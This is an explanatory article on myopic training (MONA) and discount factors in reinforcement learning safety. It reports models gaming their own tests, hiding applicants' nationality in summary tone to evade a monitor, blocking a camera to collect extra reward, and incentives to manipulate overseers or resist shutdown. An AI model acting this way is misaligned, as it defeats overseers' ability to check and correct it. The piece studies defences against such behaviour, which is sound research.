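Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 compares what the two kinds of agent have an incentive to control. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a single decision, an agent can have a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to something it is trying to maximize.

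In ordinary training, an agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state produces a reward, and all these rewards count towards the agent's objective, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

In MONA, an action affects the resulting state, which affects the immediate reward and the approval. The action also affects later states and rewards, but these do not count towards the objective for that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over only the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it has no incentive to acquire POWER for later steps.

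The incentive to control the approval is a serious exception, because the agent can gain by making a human rater believe that a bad action is good. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its training objective. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent may learn a different goal and take a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this but does not prevent it.

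### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and had two steps per episode.

In the first step of the coding environment, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. In the second step, the model wrote the program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The environment had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, it was prompted to be a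 bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, so the first reward was high, and the program passed them all. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned the same constant.

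The MONA model sorted the list. It had lower measured reward than the other model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model saw in training. MONA only stops success in the second step from reinforcing easy tests. It does not penalise them, because easy and thorough tests can receive the same reward in the first step. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, and the difference between them held across ten runs of each method.

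### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The second environment modelled an agent that hides its reasoning. The model read an invented loan application, summarized it, and decided from the summary whether to accept. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct answer in every case, and the sign of their cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases.

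The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one with access to the nationality could average 1. Under ordinary training, secretly passing on the nationality in the summary could therefore increase the model's reward for writing it by up to 0.6. Under MONA, doing so added nothing to the reward for that step, because only the monitor's score counted.

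The model with ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, it praised the Welsh applicant's finances and warned about the English applicant's very thin margin. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in the applications but not the correct answers, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

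The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried.

They also tested whether the strategy took two coordinated steps. Early in training, a separate model that they did not train could use the hidden information almost as well as the trained one, because a gloomy summary makes any reader more likely to reject. Later, the trained model used the hidden information in its own summaries much better than the separate model did, so its two steps had become coordinated.

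### Blocking a camera

The third environment was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera's view, it can push in both. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so hacking increases the total reward whenever the agent can manage it.

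The approval was the future value of each action under a policy that performs the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added to imitate a poor overseer. With accurate approval, the myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

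Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, a longer horizon was safe when the hack was harder, but a designer would rarely know in advance how many steps a hack takes.

The results also held for a neural network trained with PPO. Using the original researchers' released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. These figures confirm the published ones but do not come from a new training run. Farquhar and colleagues also began MONA training with an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the strategy.

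Farquhar and colleagues also tried to study collusion between two agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The ordinarily trained agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in their bids, but never settled on one, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. All the successful demonstrations therefore come from environments built to make hacking easy to observe, and the language-model ones are only two steps long.

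### How the overseer forms its approval

In another version of the loan experiment, approval was based on results instead of the overseer's judgement. A separate model, which stayed fixed during training, read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the other model to make the decisions that earned reward.

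The optimization was still myopic, since no later reward reinforced the summary, but the approval included information about later consequences. At the extreme, an overseer could let the whole episode play out and use the final reward as the approval for each action, which would make MONA the same as ordinary training.

The safest option is for the overseer to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. Asking a prediction market instead could bring in more knowledge but also more risk. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict that the loan decision will earn a high reward, and raise the approval without telling the overseer why.

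An action can itself manipulate the overseer, even one who never sees outcomes. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The propaganda may win the overseer's approval if they read it, but without reading it they are less able to judge the novel's effects. Keeping information from the overseer therefore makes manipulation harder but approval less accurate.

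Heath tested approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the first minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely manages to do anything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

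### Single-step hacks and the choice of horizon

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. A separate penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this. A chatbot that flatters its users to get better ratings is also hacking in a single step.

The method therefore depends on how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage. They argue that a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation than a long plan does. For a highly capable agent, a safe step might have to be very short, and they do not know how short.

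MONA also lowers performance, because an agent that learns only plans its overseer finds promising will miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably not have reinforced that move. They intended MONA for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect. For the systems of 2025, they preferred better monitoring and did not recommend MONA.

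A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimize reward over a window of several steps, after which approval replaces reward. A longer window usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack its reward, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this is only a rule of thumb.

In one example, the upper of two paths gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that optimizes one step takes the upper path and earns a total of 91, while an agent that optimizes two steps takes the lower path and earns −91.

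| Steps the agent optimizes | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

If the reward of 100 came from a reward hack, the agent with the shortest horizon would find it by accident, and lengthening the horizon to two steps would prevent this. More generally, an agent can carry out a hack longer than its horizon if the preparatory steps happen to earn reward themselves. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning, because long hacks are hard to find by chance. But they cannot prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks above a certain length.

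### What sets the horizon in language-model training

Developers of language models rarely use the discount factor to make training myopic, since they usually leave γ at 1. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have seldom explored other values. In the usual setup, each token (a word or part of a word) is one step, and the only reward comes at the end of the response. At γ = 0, only the last token would get any reward. At γ = 0.999, the reward would have a weight of about 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response and about 0.00005 at the start of a 10,000-token one.

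With γ = 1, the end of the episode sets the horizon. If a developer rewards each reply separately, training does not reinforce a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Agents that use tools or explore simulated worlds often have much longer episodes. *EPO* (2025), for example, uses γ = 1 in its experiments and gives every turn of a task the same reward for the final outcome. An early turn that prepares a hack therefore gets full credit if the hack succeeds.

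MONA's language-model experiments treat a whole reply as one step and split each episode into single steps, each with its own reward. Rewards at every step do not make training myopic on their own. Ordinary training in the coding and loan environments also gave a reward at each step, but later rewards still reinforced earlier steps.

Credit assignment, the way a training method divides the final reward among the tokens, also affects what the model learns from a long episode. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the scores are about 1.73 and −0.58. *OPPO* (2026) explains that every token in a response gets the same score, whether or not it contributed to the result. GRPO therefore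 reinforces the first step of a successful hack as strongly as the last.

PPO instead trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial response. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when γ is 1 and the only reward is for success at the end, the true credit for a token is the change it makes in the probability of eventual success. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing its own tests, and writing an easy test raises this to 80%. That test gets a credit of 0.5, even though the reward arrives much later.

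PPO has another setting, λ, that looks like a discount factor. It controls how much the credit for a token depends on estimates made later in the response. Lowering it does not make training myopic, because even an estimate from the next token includes the chance of later success. With exact value estimates and the lowest λ, the easy test would still get a credit of 0.5.

Some developers use a γ slightly below 1 in this calculation to reduce noise, while leaving the final reward undiscounted, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). The method in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the training signal for tokens after uncertain ones. This mostly affects late tokens, so an early token that sets up a hack keeps nearly all its credit.

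Others discount by turn, as *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does for models that use tools. In *ProCredit*'s tests, compared with ordinary GRPO training, a γ of 0.95 per turn shortened trajectories by 9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 20% for one with 9 billion. Accuracy fell, mostly on medium and hard tasks. Even this discount is far from myopic, because the first turn of a 20-turn hack still gets about 38% of the final reward as credit.

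## When a shorter horizon makes an agent more reckless

A low discount factor removes an agent's reason to prepare a reward hack that increases its reward many steps later. It also removes the agent's reason to prevent an accident many steps away, because prevention also means giving up reward now for a distant result.

### Delayed harm and the cost of waiting

Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 in 20 steps. The agent takes it if

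1 > 10γ²⁰, so γ < 0.891

Suppose another action gives a reward of −1 now and +10 in 20 steps. The agent takes this action only if γ is above 0.891. Below that threshold, it refuses this action but accepts the one whose small immediate gain leads to a large loss.

The agent could be accepting the small loss to seize resources it will use later, or to service a brake, in which case the later gain of 10 is an accident avoided. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no γ stops the agent from seizing resources while still having it service the brake. A designer can find such a γ only if the two cases differ in size or delay. If the resources take 100 steps to produce their gain and the brake would fail in 20, any γ between 0.891 and 0.977 works.

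A short horizon can be dangerous even when the harm is immediate. Suppose a task is worth 10, and doing it without approval carries a 3% chance of an immediate loss of 100. Acting now is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Waiting five steps for approval removes the risk and is worth 10γ⁵. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 9.51, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only 5.90, so the agent acts. The agent with γ = 0.9 gives the immediate risk its full weight but heavily discounts the delayed reward. Discounting makes any safeguard that takes time less attractive, unless the task brings a loss, in which case discounting favours delay.

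### Deciding on less evidence

Agents often wait in order to gather information. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, studied agents that can pay for noisy tests before making one final choice. They varied γ in three tasks:

- In the diagnosis task, the agent must identify which of four conditions is present. Each test costs 1, a correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50.
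- In the bandit task, the agent looks for the best of four slot machines. Each inspection costs 0.5, the best machine pays 10 and the others pay 1.
- In the tiger task, the agent listens, at a cost of 1, to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. The right door earns 10 and the wrong one loses 100.

One agent planned for reward alone. Another also received a bonus for each test, equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty. The table shows how often each made the right choice over 500 episodes.

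| Task and agent | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with bonus | 86.4% | 89.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 88.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Bandit, with bonus | 59.2% | 60.4% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Bandit, reward only | 64.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Tiger, with bonus | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Tiger, reward only | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

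When γ fell from 1 to 0.9, the agent with the bonus ran 5.8 tests per diagnosis instead of 9.7, and its share of wrong diagnoses rose from 2.6% to 13.6%. In the bandit task, its inspections fell from 5.2 to 2.1. The reward-only agent changed much less, partly because it ran few tests even at γ = 1.

Cooper and Velasquez explain the drop by an effective horizon shorter than the number of tests the agent needs. But at γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, about twice that number, so the cost of delay seems a better explanation. Another test is worthwhile if

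bonus + γ × expected improvement in the final choice > price of the test + (1 − γ) × value of choosing now

When choosing now is worth 8 in the bandit task, the last term is 0.08 at γ = 0.99 and 0.8 at γ = 0.9. Discounting at 0.9 therefore more than doubles the agent's effective loss from an inspection.

The tiger task differs because opening a door too early is so bad. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure which door hides the tiger, and opening the other door has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. The last term is then negative, so discounting gives the agent no reason to hurry. Discounting discourages further tests most when the agent already expects to do well without them.

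### Losses larger than the agent's budget

A short horizon can also encourage gambling. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when a budget runs out. An agent with a budget of 10 can lose at most 10, however bad the outcome, much as shareholders in a bankrupt company lose only what they invested. This is called limited liability. The paper measures the horizon by the number of rounds left, not by a discount factor.

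In its main example, an AI assistant's budget is the satisfaction it has built up with a user, who leaves when none remains. The assistant can reply in three ways:

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

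With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. With many rounds left, an assistant with a low budget asks for more detail instead, because losing the user would also mean losing all the later rewards. In the paper's calculations, it stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

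Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this. Close to the end, an agent with a small enough budget chooses based only on the good outcomes, ignoring how bad the others are. Over a long horizon, under certain conditions, it chooses the action most likely to keep it running. With a large enough budget, it maximizes expected reward.

Lowering γ has much the same effect as removing rounds. Suppose one safe round would secure the user for good, and every later round is worth 7 if the user stays. The two main options are then worth

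asking: 1 + 7γ/(1 − γ)

very detailed answer: 9 + 0.95 × 7γ/(1 − γ)

The assistant asks only if γ is above about 0.958. At γ = 0.9, it gambles.

A heavier penalty would not deter an assistant with a budget of 10. If the worst outcome were −1,000 instead of −100, the very detailed answer's true expected reward would fall to −40.5, but the assistant would still value it at 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative instead. In the last round, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9. This works because asking cannot lead to any of the same outcomes as the very detailed answer. Rewarding user satisfaction more would not distinguish the moderate answer from the very detailed one, since both can satisfy the user.

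The far-sighted assistant is careful here because it gains from continuing to run, and the same gain gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Lengthening the horizon to prevent gambling can therefore strengthen the incentive to resist shutdown. The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly a trained agent would respond to it.

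### A goal that is never worth reaching

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* illustrates the endless loops described earlier with a corridor of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0 and has to reach 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the whole trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also keep pushing against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step. The discounted costs are

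staying at the wall: 1/(1 − γ)

going to the goal: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

At γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for staying and 11.4 for going, so the robot stays. After 15 steps, its undiscounted penalty equals that of the whole trip, but it still doesn't leave. It goes to the goal only if γ is above about 0.916. If the goal were a charging station or a safe place to park, a robot with a lower γ would never get there.

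This failure also depends on where the robot starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot at position 2 has an expected penalty of 10.7 if it finishes and 12.9 if it turns back and stays at the wall, so it finishes. A designer who tested the robot only near the goal would miss the problem.

The paper recommends adding up the undiscounted costs until the robot reaches the goal. Minimizing the average cost per step also avoids discounting, but it does not always work. If the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, the trip costs an average of 3 per step and staying costs an average of 1, so the robot stays unless reaching the goal earns a bonus of more than 10.

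### Safety that worsens before it improves

An agent's behaviour may not change in a single direction as γ increases. In the hazard fork that Samiei and colleagues describe, the agent takes the harmful branch only at intermediate values of γ, so a designer who tested only very low and very high values would miss this.

In another fork, one branch gives 10 at once and the other leads to a jackpot worth 200γ⁴. Here the agent switches only once, to the jackpot, when γ rises above about 0.47. Descartes' rule of signs explains the difference. If the rewards on one branch are subtracted from those on the other at each step, the agent's preference can switch no more often than the results change sign. The results are −10 and then 200 in the jackpot fork, which change sign once, and −10, 50 and −50 in the hazard fork, which change sign twice.

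Some AI safety researchers expect a similar reversal in advanced agents. An agent whose goals match its designers' is safest with a very long horizon, because it then considers all the consequences of its actions. With a shorter horizon, it becomes less safe because it is willing to destroy resources for short-term benefits. If the horizon keeps shrinking, the agent eventually becomes so short-sighted that it can do little damage and is easier to control. The point at which safety starts to improve depends on how capable the agent is. A very capable agent might do a great deal of harm within hours, and even a horizon of seconds might not be safe.

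A small example shows why capability matters. Suppose a scheme costs 1 now, brings a gain of 10 after k steps and causes a loss of 100 after 20 steps. Its value is

−1 + 10γᵏ − 100γ²⁰

A more capable agent gets the gain sooner, so its k is smaller.

| Steps until the gain (k) | Values of γ at which the agent goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 5 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.88 |

The slowest agent refuses the scheme at every γ, because either the loss or the initial cost outweighs the gain. The fastest agent refuses it if γ is above 0.88, because it then gives enough weight to the loss. A designer who wanted to stop the fastest agent by shortening its horizon would have to lower γ below 0.10, which leaves an effective horizon of about 1.1 steps.

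All this assumes that the agent's reward includes the loss of 100. If the reward leaves it out, the last term disappears, and an agent with k = 5 goes ahead at every γ above 0.63. Lowering γ can then only make the agent safer. The case for a short horizon is therefore stronger the less confident designers are that the reward includes the harm.

### Charging for harm at the time of choice

If a designer can predict a delayed harm, they can penalise the agent for it as soon as it acts. When an action brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 later, subtracting the 10 immediately makes the agent refuse the action at every γ. In the approval example, an agent with γ = 0.9 waits if the extra penalty for acting without approval is at least 1.10. At γ = 0.5, the penalty has to be at least 6.69, because waiting is then worth only 0.31.

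MONA's forward-looking approval works similarly, since an overseer judges an action's later effects before they occur. Both methods account only for harms that someone foresees. A charge can also fail if the agent's remaining budget is too small to cover it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that penalties rarely guarantee safety, because enough reward can outweigh them. It recommends constraints, which separate what the designer wants from what must not happen. In the standard version, a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives safety costs as well as rewards. It looks for the highest reward among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

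### Safety constraints and their horizon

Discounting the safety costs too brings back the problem of delayed harm. Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of an accident in the next 100 steps. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates such a target to the discount factor and calculates the constraint it requires. For illustration, suppose each accident has a cost of 1. An accident within 100 steps adds at least γ¹⁰⁰ to the discounted cost, so limiting the expected cost to 0.01 × γ¹⁰⁰ is enough to meet the target. That limit is 0.0037 at γ = 0.99 but about 0.0000003 at γ = 0.9, and the smaller limit would be very hard to check from experience.

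Forbidding unsafe states does not solve this either. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from those where the agent's policy will also keep it safe later. For example, a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall is safe for now. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the main drawback of constrained decision processes as their lack of rigorous guarantees of lasting safety. It surveys methods that use reachability analysis to identify the states from which an agent can avoid failure and keep it within them.

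A designer can also give safety costs a longer horizon than rewards. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy to do a robot's task and another to steer the robot away from danger. A separate estimate of risk determines which policy is in control:

risk = sum over future steps t of γ_risk^t × probability of an accident at step t

An accident ends the episode, so at γ_risk = 1 the estimated risk is the probability that an accident ever happens. Suppose the recovery policy takes control when the risk exceeds 0.3, and the robot is certain to crash if it stays on course. The recovery policy then takes control 5 steps before the crash if γ_risk is 0.8, 11 steps before if it is 0.9, and 119 steps before if it is 0.99. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ_risk is too high, the estimated risk spreads across so many states that it no longer distinguishes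 safe ones from dangerous ones.

In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to accidents for Thananjeyan and colleagues' method was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot, it was 3 times as high. However, they gave most of the competing methods the same γ_risk, so the separate horizon does not explain this advantage. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when accidents occurred. The robot had enough warning to switch policies but could not avoid the accident. They suggest using such warnings to call a human supervisor.

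*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead estimates the probability of staying safe over a fixed window of the next H steps. A designer can set this safety horizon directly, but an accident just beyond the window does not affect the estimate.

### Planning with two discount factors

Using different discount factors for reward and safety can make an agent postpone being careful. Suppose a risky action earns a reward of 1 and has a safety cost of 0.5 each time the agent takes it. The agent discounts rewards at 0.9 and costs at 0.99, and maximizes the first total minus the second. Taking the action at step t adds

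0.9ᵗ − 0.5 × 0.99ᵗ

This is positive for steps 0 to 7 and negative afterwards, so the agent plans to take the risk eight times and then stop. But if it makes a new plan at every step and counts the present as step 0 each time, it never stops.

An agent can avoid this by keeping track of how much time has passed. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria* that adding time to the state turns a problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimizing one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different discount factor, within a limit.

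Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, note that designers of constrained agents often use a higher discount factor for costs than for rewards, and that the best policy may then need to depend on past events. Their agent tracks a budget, the expected future cost it may still incur, and a filter called a shield adjusts the agent's choices to fit that budget. Suppose, ignoring one step of discounting, that the budget is 2 and that the expected cost is 5 for the agent's preferred action and 1 for the safest action. The shield lets the agent take its preferred action with probability 1/4 and makes it take the safest one otherwise, for an expected cost of 2.

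The costs are estimates, and if the largest error in them is Δ, the expected total cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ/(1 − γ_cost)

With an error of 0.01, the possible excess is 0.2 at γ_cost = 0.9, 2 at 0.99 and 20 at 0.999. The budgets in the experiments were 5 or 10, so at 0.999 this guarantee would be of little use. A longer safety horizon lets the agent account for later harm but requires much more accurate cost estimates.

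Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task. It stayed within the limit throughout the two running tasks and after a short initial period in the two circling tasks. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, some runs exceeded the limit. The only method that stayed safe there earned very little reward. These tests compared complete algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of a longer horizon for costs.
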